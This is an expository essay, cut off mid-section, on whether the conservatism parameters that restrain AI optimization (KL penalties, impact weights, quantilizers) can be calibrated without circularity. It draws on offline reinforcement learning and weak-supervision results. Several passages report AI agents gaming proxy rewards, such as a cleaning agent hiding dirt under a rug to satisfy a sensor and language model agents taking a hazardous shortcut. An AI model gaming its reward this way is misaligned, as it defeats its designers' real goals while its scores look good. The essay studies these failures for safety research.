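# The circularity objection to calibrating conservatism parameters

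## Three ways to hold back an AI system, and the number each one needs

A conservatism parameter is a number that limits how hard an AI system pursues the objective its designers gave it. Designers use these parameters because the objective is nearly always an imperfect stand-in for what they want, and pursuing it with full force can cause harm. The number has to be strict enough to restrain the system but loose enough to let it do useful work. The circularity objection is that anyone who can judge harm well enough to pick the right number could, it seems, have the system optimize that judgment directly, and would then not need the restraint. Evaluating this objection requires knowing what the restraints are and how changing the number affects a system.

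### Proxies and true objectives

The true objective is what the designers want, including the avoidance of harm, and they cannot write it down in full. They can only give the system a proxy, a written or learned objective whose value mostly goes up when things go well. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, attribute the difficulty to the part of the objective that has little to do with the task. The designers of a cleaning robot can easily describe a clean floor, but it is far harder to list everything else in the building that should stay as it was, and the proxy gives no weight to whatever they leave out.

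Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a small example of this: a five-by-five grid with four dirty cells, a disposal bin and a cleaning robot. The robot could carry dirt to the bin or cover it with a rug. The proxy was a sensor that counted the cells not showing dirt, so both actions earned the same credit. After 500 episodes of training on the sensor reading, the agent reached a proxy reward of 23 out of a possible 24 but had delivered no dirt, which the reward alone does not reveal. Osei also wrote two policies by hand (a policy is a rule that fixes how a system acts in each situation) and ran them on 20 layouts. The policy that carried dirt to the bin averaged 23.9 on the sensor and delivered 3.6 of the four loads, while the policy that covered the dirt scored 24.0 and delivered none.

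Osei put that gap there on purpose, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is. Language models show a similar gap in games that were not designed with them in mind. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) ran several models through a set of grid games from 2017. In one game, a shortcut runs through a hazard, and GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 points on the visible score and 13.4 on a hidden score that counted the hazard. The prompts did not describe the goal, so part of the gap may be misunderstanding. But the gap widened when Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models, from 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, directly on the visible score.

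Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy measure to stop tracking its target once someone aims at the measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, illustrates the mild case with a coach who drafts basketball players by height alone. The coach gets decent players, but on average they are less good than their height suggested. In the severe case, strong optimization pushes a system out of the range where proxy and target went together, into a region where they have little to do with each other. Weak optimization may not reveal that this region exists. Overoptimization means pushing the proxy so far that the true objective gets worse while the proxy still rises. Researchers have since measured this effect in language models.

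Designers can respond by writing better proxies, or they can keep the flawed proxy and use conservatism parameters to limit how strongly the system optimizes it.

### The KL coefficient

Developers of language models usually limit how far training may move the model. They begin with a base policy, the trusted or familiar behaviour from which the system may depart only so far, which in practice is an earlier version of the same model. Then they train the model to maximize

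E[proxy] − β · KL(policy ‖ base)

E[proxy] is the average proxy score of the policy's outputs. KL divergence measures how far the new policy is from the base policy. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability under the new policy to its probability under the base policy, averaged over the new policy's outputs. The divergence is zero if the policies are identical, and ln 1000, about 6.9, if the new policy always gives an answer the base policy gave once in a thousand tries. The KL coefficient β is the number of points subtracted from the proxy score per unit of divergence, so in the second case the policy loses 0.69 points at β = 0.1 and 0.07 points at β = 0.01. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the formula to control theory of the mid-2000s and its adoption for language models to work by Ziegler and colleagues in 2019.

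The best policy under this formula has an exact form, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, derives it:

policy(y) ∝ base(y) · exp(proxy(y) / β)

Each output y starts with its base probability and gets a boost that depends on its proxy score. When β is very large, the boost is nearly the same for every output, so the result nearly matches the base policy. As β shrinks toward zero, probability concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs that the base policy could produce. At exactly zero, the base policy drops out of the objective, which leaves an ordinary maximizer of the proxy score.

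Between those ends the change can be abrupt. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyse a toy case in which an automated judge scores good outputs correctly and gives an undeserved bonus to a rare class of bad ones. Put the share of bad outputs under the base policy at 1 percent and the bonus at one point. On typical outputs the judge looks close to perfect. Training against it at β = 1 raises the share of bad outputs to 2.7 percent. At β = 0.2 the share is 60 percent, and at β = 0.1 it is 99.6 percent. (Dandapanthula and colleagues write the weight on the penalty as 1/β, so in their notation a larger β means a looser restraint.)

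Strictness also has drawbacks. In experiments for *PrAg-PO* (2026), a method for training language models on mathematics, a fairly large coefficient of 0.04 delayed training collapse but kept the model so close to its base policy that accuracy suffered.

### The impact weight

The KL penalty charges a system for behaving unusually. An impact penalty charges it for changing the world:

reward − λ · deviation from a baseline

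Here the reward is the proxy, the baseline is what would have happened otherwise, and the impact weight λ sets how heavily deviation from the baseline counts against the reward. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) proposed an early version, with μ in place of λ. Its baseline was the world in which the AI was never turned on. One way it suggested to measure deviation was to track millions or billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange, in the hope that no AI could gain great power without disturbing some of them. It also called for an upper limit on the task reward, so that success at the task could never outweigh the penalty for an enormous impact.

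*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, and penalizes the total change in the agent's ability to achieve a list of other goals. A robot that breaks a vase, for example, becomes less able to achieve every goal involving vases. Even with randomly generated goals on the list, the penalty kept an agent in a small gridworld from irreversibly pushing a crate into a corner. The paper loosely describes λ, the penalty's weight, as the designer's belief about how wrong the reward might be. In the gridworlds, reaching the goal gave a reward of 1 and, after scaling, a penalty of exactly λ, for a net reward of 1 − λ, so the agent never went to the goal when λ was above 1. When λ was small, the side effects came back.

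Setting λ = 0 gives an ordinary maximizer, and a very large λ gives a system that sticks to its baseline, which usually means doing nothing. Whether doing nothing is safe depends on the job. Lindner and colleagues point out that a cleaning robot can safely stop at any time, but a system driving a car on a highway cannot. They also note that λ has to convert units, because reward and deviation may be on unrelated scales, so a value that worked for one system is a poor guide to the value another needs.

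### The quantile

A quantilizer stops short of picking the best option it can find. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, introduced the idea in 2015. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the institute's summary of her work, gives the example of a system with orders to make money on the stock market and no regard for whether it causes a crash. A maximizer would crash the market if that paid best. A quantilizer begins instead with a base policy, for instance the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely a human is to take them. It ranks those actions by the proxy, discards all but the top fraction q, and picks at random from the remainder:

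policy(a) = base(a) / q for actions a in the top fraction q, and 0 for all others

The quantile q is the fraction of the base policy's possible actions, ranked from best-looking down, that the system draws from. At q = 1 the system behaves exactly like the base policy. At q = 0.01 it draws from the best-looking 1 percent. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer over whatever the base policy might do. A larger q is therefore more conservative, which is easy to get backwards because "the top 1 percent" sounds more demanding than "the top half".

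In the toy case with the mistaken judge, bad outputs are 1 percent of what the base policy produces, and the judge ranks them above everything else. At q = 0.1 they make up a tenth of what the quantilizer picks, and at q = 0.01 they make up all of it. The tenfold rise at q = 0.1 is the worst case, since Taylor proved that a quantilizer's expected cost is never more than 1/q times that of its base policy. Another advantage is that q has no units. Its effect depends only on how the proxy ranks actions, so doubling every score changes nothing, whereas a carefully chosen β or λ would no longer be right. *Embedded Agency* is less favorable, warning that loosening the restraint will seem to improve performance while adding risk, until a failure that may be sudden.

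| Restraint | Parameter | Loosest setting | Strictest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | KL coefficient β | β = 0: ordinary maximizer | β very large: copy of the base policy |
| Impact penalty | Impact weight λ | λ = 0: ordinary maximizer | λ very large: stays at the baseline, often inaction |
| Quantilizer | Quantile q | q near 0: maximizer over the base policy's actions | q = 1: copy of the base policy |

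Strictness rises with all three numbers.

### One agent, three settings

Suppose an agent with an impact penalty has three plans to choose from. Doing nothing has a proxy utility of 0 and an impact of 0, a useful plan has a proxy utility of 0.6 and an impact of 1, and a catastrophic plan has a proxy utility of 1 and an impact of 10. The agent subtracts λ times the impact from each plan's proxy utility and takes the plan with the highest result, so the value of λ determines which plan it takes.

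| Plan | Proxy utility | Impact | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 0.2 | Score at λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 |
| Useful plan | 0.6 | 1 | −0.4 | **0.4** | 0.58 |
| Catastrophe | 1 | 10 | −9 | −1 | **0.8** |

At λ = 1 the agent sits still. At λ = 0.2 it carries out the useful plan, and at λ = 0.02 it brings about the catastrophe. The proxy, the impact measure and the list of plans are the same in all three columns. Only the setting differs, a setting being one particular value of a conservatism parameter. Calibration is the act of choosing it. (Statisticians also call a judge "calibrated" when its scores match the facts, which is a separate matter.)

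With the labels in the first column, 0.2 is clearly the right choice among the three. But those labels come from the designers. Without them, the bottom row is just the plan with the highest proxy utility and a large impact, which isn't necessarily harmful. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant with a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. The penalty can steer the plant toward a reaction that produces less waste, most of it toxic, and away from one whose waste is harmless. They argue that no value of λ fixes this, because a high value shuts the plant down and a low one leaves the risk of toxic waste.

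*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) uses a penalty of this kind and treats how to select λ as the central question. *Embedded Agency* raises a similar question about quantilizers, asking how anyone would estimate the base policy's expected error or settle on an acceptable level of risk. According to Lindner and colleagues, the common practice with impact penalties is to start with a high λ and lower it until the system does what its designers want. That procedure needs an evaluator, meaning any person, test or model that judges how harmful or valuable behaviour is, and the evaluator has to be right before λ drops low enough for the system to choose the catastrophic action. This leaves open who or what could serve as the evaluator, and what evidence would be used to choose λ.

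## The objection, premise by premise

The circularity objection has three premises and takes the form of a dilemma.

1. To choose a setting well, someone must judge how much harm the system would do at different settings.
2. An evaluator able to judge that could serve as the system's objective.
3. A system with that objective would not need the restraint.

If no such evaluator exists, by premise 1 nobody can choose the setting well. If one exists, by premises 2 and 3 the designers can give it to the system as an objective and remove the restraint. So a conservatism parameter is either impossible to calibrate or unnecessary.

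No published work appears to state the whole argument. Researchers have stated parts of it, mostly in passing, while discussing related problems such as how to define impact or how to learn from logged data.

### Why choosing a setting seems to require judging harm

Stuart Armstrong's *"How Conservative" Should the Partial Maximisers Be?* (2020) comes closest to stating premise 1. Armstrong considers quantilizers and agents that restrain themselves through pessimism. Their behaviour is clear at either extreme of the conservatism parameter. Designers want an intermediate setting, but without a full statement of the true objective, nobody knows how well an agent with that setting would serve it.

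Armstrong sketches two ways the true value might vary with the quantile q. On one curve, the value drops sharply as soon as q falls below a critical point. On the other, q can go much lower before the value drops, and the best results lie below the first curve's critical point. No single q suits both curves, and the designers don't know which one describes their world. Armstrong concludes that there is "no principled way" to set q.

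A commenter replied that a critical point should show up as a large gap in the scores the agent uses to rank its actions. That would be true if the scores came from the true objective, but a quantilizer ranks actions by the proxy, which may jump at a harmless action and rise smoothly past a disastrous one.

Armstrong and Levinstein had earlier traced the difficulty to the same problem the cleaning robot illustrates, which is that designers can often describe the good they want but cannot define the harms in advance.

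Under the standard interpretations of the impact weight λ, a designer needs prior knowledge or beliefs about the task to choose it well. If λ expresses a belief about how wrong the reward might be, as Turner and colleagues suggest, the designer needs some knowledge of how far the proxy departs from the true objective. Lindner and colleagues instead read λ as a Lagrange multiplier, so each weight corresponds to a cap on impact, and the agent with the penalty behaves like one that maximizes its reward without exceeding the cap. In the earlier example with three plans, λ = 0.2 leads to the same choice as any cap from 1 to just under 10. A cap is easier to think about than a weight, but a designer who sets the cap at 5 must already believe that an impact of 1 is acceptable and an impact of 10 is not.

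The problem arises in practice in offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy from logs of past behaviour and doesn't let it act in the real environment until deployment. Its main conservatism parameter controls how closely the new policy must follow the old one that produced the logs. Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2022), in *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that nobody can realistically tune this parameter from the logs, since that would involve "knowing when the evaluation method itself cannot be trusted any more". They let a human operator adjust it while the system runs.

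Most researchers in the field get around the difficulty by using the access to the environment that offline learning is supposed to do without. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2023) points out that papers usually report results for the best settings, which researchers found by running the policies in that environment.

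Researchers who work on language models are more open about needing such access. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) presents a method for reducing reward hacking, which is the exploitation of flaws in a proxy reward. Someone must tune the method's weights, ideally against a "gold reward" that represents the true objective. Nobody can query the gold reward at will, so the tuning uses a few inputs with a limited number of scored outputs for each. This fits premise 1, because the choice of weights uses some information about the true objective. But that information is limited, and it is not obvious that a system could safely maximize a few dozen scores.

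### From a good judge to a good objective

Premises 2 and 3 most closely resemble an argument about impact measures that Evan Hubinger made in *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* (2019). He argued that adding an impact measure to a training objective could make up for the objective's flaws only if the measure captured basically everything people might care about, and he didn't see what benefit it would then provide. He preferred amplification, a proposal to build the training signal from the answers of a person working with AI assistants. He added that if impact mattered, this process should compute it without explicit instructions.

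Daniel Filan reached a similar view through a different argument in a 2019 discussion thread, *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*. Any computer that does something important changes the physical world a great deal. Its heat moves air molecules, which changes later weather, and people who wait for it to finish meet at different times and have different children. An impact measure that ignores these effects and counts only what matters must describe the world in nearly the same terms that people use when they value it. Filan suspected that building such a measure would take about as much human input as value learning, training a system to infer what people want. One could then use that input for value learning and drop the impact measure. He called this more of an impression than a belief.

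Hubinger and Filan were both talking about the measure of impact, not the weight on it. The doubt applies only partly to the weight, because a designer can rely more on one and less on the other. If the measure tracked harm exactly, in the same units as the reward, the weight would be 1. With a cruder measure, the designer has to rely more on the weight, and sometimes no weight is adequate, as with the chemical plant where no λ would separate toxic waste from harmless waste. Lindner and colleagues consider repairing the measure by including the value of different side effects. Someone would then have to write value functions that work in every state the system might reach, which brings back the misspecification that the penalty was meant to fix.

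Among statements about tuning itself, the closest to premise 2 comes from Swazinna and colleagues. Tuning an offline system requires a way to evaluate the resulting policies. They observe that if this method assesses policies more accurately than the one used in training, it should replace that one.

That supports premise 2 but not premise 3. A more accurate evaluator can still be wrong. Swazinna and colleagues add that the problem of not knowing where the data are good enough to optimize on seems never to go away. After the swap, the system has a better proxy but still needs a restraint, perhaps a looser one. Premise 3 holds only for an evaluator so good that a system could maximize its score without limit and do no harm.

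### The regress

An imperfect evaluator leads to a different argument, a regress. Suppose the evaluator sometimes gives dangerous policies high scores. A careful designer will make its estimates conservative, for example by having it report a low estimate when uncertainty is high. How low the estimate should be is a new caution parameter, and choosing it requires another evaluator, which will have its own flaws.

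The dilemma assumes that the evaluator is good, which makes the restraint superfluous. The regress starts from the opposite assumption, that the evaluator is flawed, so calibration never finishes. A reply can therefore answer one without answering the other. For example, proof that every evaluator is unsafe to maximize would answer the dilemma but make the regress worse.

The regress already arises in offline reinforcement learning. Zhang and Jiang (2021), in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call it "a chicken-and-egg situation" because the methods for comparing policies often have to learn functions of their own, and so have their own hyperparameters to tune. Liu and colleagues give examples, including a kind of estimator that reweights the logged episodes by how likely the new policy would be to produce them and clips extreme weights. Its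 results are sensitive to the clipping threshold.

Economists met the same regress decades earlier when thinking about people. Herbert Simon wanted to replace economic theory's perfectly rational agent with one that has only the information and computing power that real organisms have (*Bounded Rationality*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). One such agent is the satisficer, which takes the first option it finds that is good enough. But deciding what counts as good enough takes deliberation. Deliberation takes time and effort, as Conlisk argued in *Why Bounded Rationality?* (1996), so an agent that wants to do as well as possible has to work out how much deliberation is worthwhile, which takes more deliberation. Mongin's *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?* discusses this regress while questioning whether optimizing is always rational.

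Thorstad, in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, reviews two ways that philosophers have tried to stop it. They can ask less of a rational agent, or judge its actions by the quality of the thinking behind them. Neither helps someone calibrating an AI system much, because both change the standard for calling a choice rational, and a badly restrained system does the same damage whether or not its designers chose the setting rationally.

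For calibration, designers can better stop the regress by reaching a number they can check against data they already have. Liu and colleagues built a selection method around the Bellman error, which is roughly how far a policy's predicted value at one step differs from the reward it then receives plus its predicted value at the next step. Because this is a prediction error, they can choose the method's own settings by testing on a held-back part of the logs. However, the method generally rests on stronger assumptions than estimating a policy's value directly. Swazinna and colleagues describe an even simpler case. One weight in their system controls how faithfully the policy copies the logged actions at its most conservative setting, and anyone can check that by comparing the policy's actions with the log.

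Neither check covers behaviour that isn't in the logs. The regress therefore ends fairly quickly for questions about familiar behaviour, but it persists for questions about the unfamiliar behaviour that a looser restraint permits.

### Four meanings of "able to judge harm"

The dilemma is valid only if "able to judge harm" refers to the same ability in premises 1 and 2, but the phrase could refer to at least four different tasks. The table applies these tasks to the earlier agent, which sat still at λ = 1, did something useful at λ = 0.2 and caused a catastrophe at λ = 0.02.

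| Task | In the three-plan example | Enough to choose a setting? | Enough to serve as the objective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank a few finished policies | Say which of the three agents behaves best | Yes, if looking at their behaviour is safe | No |
| Estimate one policy's harm rate | Say how often the agent at λ = 0.2 does damage | Yes, if repeated for each candidate setting | No |
| Predict an untried policy's harm | Say what the agent would do at λ = 0.02 before anyone runs it | Yes, and necessary if a trial could be catastrophic | Only if it works for any policy at all |
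| Score every plan a search might find | Give a low score to the catastrophe and to every harmful plan nobody listed | Yes, with much to spare | Yes |

Where trials are safe, premise 1 requires only ranking or estimating. Someone who watches the three agents in a simulation can easily pick the one at λ = 0.2. Premise 2 requires the evaluator to score every plan, because an optimizer that uses the evaluator as its objective will search for the highest score, and one disastrous plan that is scored too highly is enough to ruin the result. A person could be good at the ranking but very bad at the scoring. On this reading, the argument uses one phrase for two abilities, so its conclusion does not follow.

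That is the basic answer to the dilemma, but ranking policies is not always easy. Liu and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, picking the best policy from logged data is as hard as estimating what a policy is worth. The proof shows how to turn a method that reliably picks the better of two policies into a method that estimates the value of one:

1. Build a slightly larger environment in which the first action is a choice between taking a fixed payment r and stopping, or going on to follow the policy.
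2. Ask the selection method which option is better.
3. If it picks the payment, lower r. If it picks the policy, raise r. Then ask again.

Each answer halves the range in which the policy's value can lie, so ten questions narrow it to about a thousandth of its original width. The selection method must therefore need roughly as much data as an estimator does. In the worst case, the number of logged episodes an estimator needs grows exponentially with the length of the task. With two possible actions at each of 21 steps, it is on the order of 2²⁰, about a million, and requiring more precision multiplies that number further.

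The worst case is not necessarily typical. For example, if all the candidates are equally good, any choice is correct, even if their value is hard to estimate. Experiments have had mixed results. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) found in a large set of tests that they could reliably rank policies trained with different settings using only logged data. Liu and colleagues trained 90 policies for Atari games, varying the length of training and the conservatism parameter, and found that a standard estimator's scores had little relation to how well the policies played.

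The two findings are compatible, because Paine and colleagues got their good rankings only after carefully choosing the training algorithm and the estimator, and the 90 Atari policies cover a single pairing of the two. But a designer without access to the real environment has to know in advance that the pairing is good.

Having to judge a million plans instead of three also doesn't by itself make an evaluator that is fit for calibration unfit as an objective. Liu and colleagues also show that selection needs at most a logarithmic factor more data than estimation. Under the usual statistics, going from three candidates to a million raises the data requirement only about fourfold if the designer wants 95 percent confidence in all the estimates at once. If random noise were the evaluator's only flaw, premise 2 would be fairly plausible.

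The calculation assumes that the evaluator can estimate every candidate's value soundly, but the estimators that Liu and colleagues discuss can do so only if the data cover every candidate. A search isn't confined to candidates in the data, so it may find plans about which the evaluator has no evidence, and more examples of ordinary behaviour won't correct the evaluator's mistakes about those plans. The gap between premise 1 and premise 2 is mostly due to this lack of evidence.

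The objection is strongest when a trial could do irreversible harm, because the designers then can't compare policies by running them. They have to predict what the agent would do at λ = 0.02 without trying it. That is much closer to the ability in premise 2, since an evaluator that could predict the harm of any untried policy could score any plan. The designers still have one advantage, which is that they need predictions for only a few values of λ, and each policy may differ little from the one before, whereas a search could arrive at any plan. This advantage is large if behaviour changes gradually with λ, but very small if it changes abruptly, as in Armstrong's post. The objection therefore has little force against restraints on frequent, reversible harms, and considerable force against restraints meant to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened.

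### Which premise each reply denies

Some people reply that nobody has to judge harm at different settings. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that keeps a list of possible models of the world and takes the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches a threshold. The agent rates each plan by its outcome under the worst of those models, and it can hand the decision to a human mentor. Raising the threshold brings in more models, which makes the agent more pessimistic.

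Cohen and Hutter proved that, given a suitable list of models, there is a threshold that makes the agent as likely as the designers want never to be the first to cause an event of a given kind. The designers don't have to define the event, which might be "everyone is probably about to be dead". They need only an upper limit on its computational complexity, meaning how much computation it takes to recognize.

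This directly challenges premise 1 but answers only half of it. Choosing a setting *well* means choosing one at which the system is both safe and useful. Cohen says he is unsure how useful the agent would be at a threshold that people could trust, and that the agent as specified is far too demanding to run. Designers can use a limit on complexity to decide how pessimistic the agent should be, but not to tell whether it would still do any useful work.

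Another kind of reply is that calibration does take some knowledge of the true objective, but that this knowledge could not serve as an objective. For example, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presents a stopping rule that uses the angle between the proxy reward and the true reward, a measure of how far apart they are, to halt optimization before the true reward can start to fall. The rule prevented overoptimization in every test, but it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

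Premise 1 holds, because whoever uses the rule has to supply the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Premise 2 fails, because the angle gives only the size of the proxy's error, not its direction. A designer who knows that the proxy is 20 degrees off still can't tell which plans are bad, and that number doesn't give a system anything to maximize. The experiments don't show where the angle would come from when the true reward is unknown.

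Victoria Krakovna made a related point about impact measures in the 2019 thread. She doubted that a useful measure could be entirely free of human values, but thought this mattered little as long as designing the measure was easier than value learning in general. Rohin Shah, whom the thread quotes, was less hopeful and expected a strong trade-off between usefulness and the combination of safety and independence from human values. If Shah is right, designers who want a useful system will have to put a good deal of human judgment into the restraint, and the question is how much less than a full objective they can specify.

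The main replies sort as follows.

| Reply | Premise denied | When the reply fails |
|---|---|---|
| The base policy's past record is enough to fix the setting | 1 | The record contains no trace of the harm in question |
| A rough setting will do | 1, as regards "well" | The range of good settings is very narrow |
| Too much caution costs less than too little, so designers can simply err on the strict side | 1, as regards "well" | Inaction is itself costly or dangerous |
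| Comparing a few settings takes less information than writing an objective | 2 | Comparing them means predicting behaviour nobody has seen |
| An evaluator can be accurate on ordinary behaviour and still fail once a system optimizes against it | 2 | The evaluator also fails on the policies under comparison |
| A better evaluator is still imperfect, so a system that maximizes it still needs a restraint | 3 | The regress has no natural stopping point |

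Designers can combine these replies, within limits. If they trust an evaluator for a handful of comparisons but not as an objective, they must make only a handful. Training thousands of policies at slightly different settings and keeping the highest-scoring one is also a search, and like direct optimization, it can select a policy that scores well because of the evaluator's mistakes.

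## When labels kept for tuning do more good as training data

Ordinary machine learning provides the closest thing to a direct test of the circularity objection. Some methods train a model on many unreliable labels and use a small set of trustworthy labels only to choose the training settings. The unreliable labels are the proxy, and the trustworthy ones are samples of the true objective. If the objection is right, users of these methods should train on the trustworthy labels directly and would lose nothing by dropping the unreliable ones. Researchers can check this by building one model that uses the trustworthy labels for tuning and another that uses them as training data, then comparing how well the two perform.

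### Two uses for the same labels

In weak supervision, simple rules do most of the labelling, for instance by looking for keywords. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) tested five such methods on eight English datasets. Four datasets involve classifying whole texts, such as news stories by topic or reviews by sentiment, two involve identifying how two things mentioned in a sentence are related, and two involve finding names and sorting them by type. Every method started from RoBERTa, a language model already trained on general text. Trustworthy labels, known as clean labels, served mainly to choose the settings, including when to stop training.

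The stopping time in training works as a conservatism parameter. When Zhu and colleagues trained a model on the noisy labels, it at first predicted the clean labels better than the noisy ones, because its earlier training had disposed it toward real patterns in language rather than crude keyword rules. With more training, it also learned the rules' mistakes. This is overoptimization on a small scale, and stopping early prevents it if someone knows when to stop.

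Zhu and colleagues first compared tuning with clean labels, tuning with noisy labels, and picking settings at random. With clean labels for tuning, every method trained a model that was right more often than the rules that produced the noisy labels. With noisy labels for tuning, the methods barely beat the rules and did no better than with random settings. Premise 1 therefore holds here, since choosing a setting well took some knowledge of the right answers. But a handful of clean labels was usually enough to beat the rules, and the benefit levelled off at around 30 per class, or around 200 sentences in the tasks with names.

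The next experiment compared training only on the clean labels with using the same labels to tune COSINE, one of the best weak-supervision methods. COSINE did better with fewer than five clean labels per class, but direct training usually did better from about ten per class.

One exception was the news dataset, where COSINE was still about 1 percent ahead of one form of direct training at 20 labels per class, although another form beat it. On OntoNotes, which has 18 types of name, direct training needed 400 sentences to get ahead, compared with 50 on the other dataset of names, which has four types. Even 400 sentences are only 0.3 percent of the noisy data that COSINE trained on.

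Direct training also avoided the regress, in which every evaluator needs tuning by another, because it outperformed the alternatives without any tuning. Zhu and colleagues picked its settings at random from the ranges in earlier papers, used the same settings for every dataset, and ran it for 6,000 steps, although it usually converged within 300.

Noisy labels can still be useful. Zhu and colleagues also tried a combined baseline, which trains on the noisy labels first and then continues on the clean ones. It used the clean labels both to choose the settings for the first phase and as training data for the second. With as few as five clean labels per class, the more elaborate methods could hardly beat the simplest version of this baseline, even when given the same extra training. With 50 per class, the noisy labels were nearly redundant. On six of the eight datasets, using them improved the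 result by less than 1 percent over clean labels alone.

The clean labels that helped most in the second phase were those that contradicted the rules. Performance dropped substantially once more than 70 percent of the clean labels agreed with the noisy ones. A clean label adds little unless it disagrees with the proxy, because the disagreement shows where the proxy is wrong.

A similar problem had arisen in image recognition, in research on semi-supervised learning, where a model learns from a few labelled pictures and many unlabelled ones. Zhu and colleagues recount that early work often trained on a few hundred labelled examples while holding back thousands more to select the model. Oliver and colleagues criticized this in 2018, since anyone with thousands of spare labels could have trained on them. Later work dropped the validation set and used one fixed group of settings for every dataset.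 Weak-supervision research also reserved labels for validation, on a larger scale. The news dataset came with 12,000 clean validation labels, and training on the full validation sets beat nearly every weak-supervision method on nearly every dataset.

### The crossover point

The number of trustworthy labels above which training on them beats using them only for tuning is the crossover point. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, made it their measure of whether weak supervision is worthwhile. They began by repeating the earlier experiments, and on five of the datasets they got these scores, in percent:

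| Dataset | Tuning only, 5 per class | Training only, 5 per class | Both, 5 per class | Tuning only, 50 per class | Training only, 50 per class | Both, 50 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AGNews) | **86.3** | 76.9 | 82.0 | 85.9 | **87.5** | 87.1 |
| Yelp reviews | 84.3 | 76.7 | **91.5** | 86.8 | **94.7** | 94.3 |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | **81.9** | 63.0 | 79.4 | 84.6 | 86.8 | **88.9** |
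| Question types (TREC) | 66.2 | 60.3 | **81.5** | 67.8 | **91.1** | 91.0 |
| Chemical relations (ChemProt) | 51.8 | 42.0 | **57.3** | 58.3 | 70.7 | **73.7** |

"Both" is the combined baseline. Tuning beats training on all five datasets at five labels per class, but loses on all five at 50 per class. With ten times as many labels, the tuned model improves by a few points on most datasets, while the model trained on the labels improves by 10 to 31 points.

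Zhang and colleagues argued that these tasks are unusually easy, with few classes, similar numbers of examples in each and no need for expertise. They assembled a harder benchmark, BoxWRENCH. Its datasets include Banking77, which contains bank customers' questions in 77 categories, and Amazon31, which contains product reviews in 31. On both, direct training had not caught up after 1,000 clean labels, whereas on four of six older datasets it had caught up before 200.

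Their comparison differs slightly from the one in the definition. Training on clean labels alone had to beat the better of two pipelines, one that used the clean labels only for tuning and one that used them for tuning and then trained on them too. This is harder than beating the first pipeline alone, so the published figures are upper limits on the point at which training overtakes pure tuning. They mostly reflect the value of keeping the noisy labels, not the value of reserving clean ones.

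Part of the disagreement also comes from comparing total labels with labels per class. Banking77 fits the earlier results fairly well, because 1,000 labels spread over its 77 classes is 13 per class, and Zhu and colleagues had already found that the relation tasks often needed 10 to 20. Amazon31 fits less well, as 1,000 labels is 32 per class. But the advantage was small, falling from 2.5 percentage points at about 360 labels to 0.2 points at 5,805.

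The hardest case for direct training was Claude9, a dataset of sentences from online terms of service in which a model has to spot eight kinds of contract term that may be unfair to consumers. More than nine in ten sentences belong to a single class, so a random sample of 200 labels includes fewer than about 20 from the other eight classes combined. With all 200 labels, direct training and the combined method were about equally accurate, at 91.3 and 91.4 percent. On a score that weights every class equally, direct training got 0.35 and the combined method 0.56. The combined method did better because it also used rules, and a person who knows the law can write a rule for a kind of term that rarely appears in a sample. A designer worried about a rare harm has a similar problem, because a random sample of behaviour will contain few examples of it, and a system can have high overall accuracy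 without having learned to recognize it.

Writing such rules takes judgment too. A law student wrote the Claude9 rules after studying 24 clean examples, and the Amazon31 rules drew on 250. The crossover figures don't count these examples, so they somewhat understate how many clean examples weak supervision needs.

A more accurate proxy can raise the crossover, so that it takes more clean labels to do without the proxy. Zhang and colleagues revised the rules that served as the proxy for the chemistry dataset, with advice from a doctoral student who knew the subject. One fix stopped keywords such as "not" from matching words like "notable". Among the examples the rules labeled, accuracy rose from 55 to 63 percent. The crossover rose from about 800 clean labels to about 1,600 on one of the two measures of performance, and by less on the other.

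In these experiments, whether to use trustworthy judgments for tuning or training depends on how many the designers can obtain (the evaluation budget). The dilemma considers only whether they can judge at all. If the crossover is 1,000 judgments, a team with 50 gets more from using them to tune a restraint, so the objection fails for that team. A team with 10,000 should train on them, as the objection recommends. In between, the combined baseline's results suggest doing both.

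Finding the crossover for a new problem requires trying both uses at several budgets. The crossover also depends on the model. RoBERTa is small by 2026 standards, and a stronger model may learn more from each clean label, which would lower the crossover. It may also be less affected by errors in noisy labels, which would raise it.

### Tuning caution without acting

Offline reinforcement learning, which learns from logged data without acting, raises the same question for systems that make decisions. It is meant for settings where trial and error would be expensive or dangerous, such as robotics, driving and health care. The log holds little evidence about actions that nobody took, so their estimated values are partly guesswork. A policy that maximizes those estimates tends to choose actions whose values are overestimated. Nearly every offline method therefore has a setting for how cautious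 it should be.

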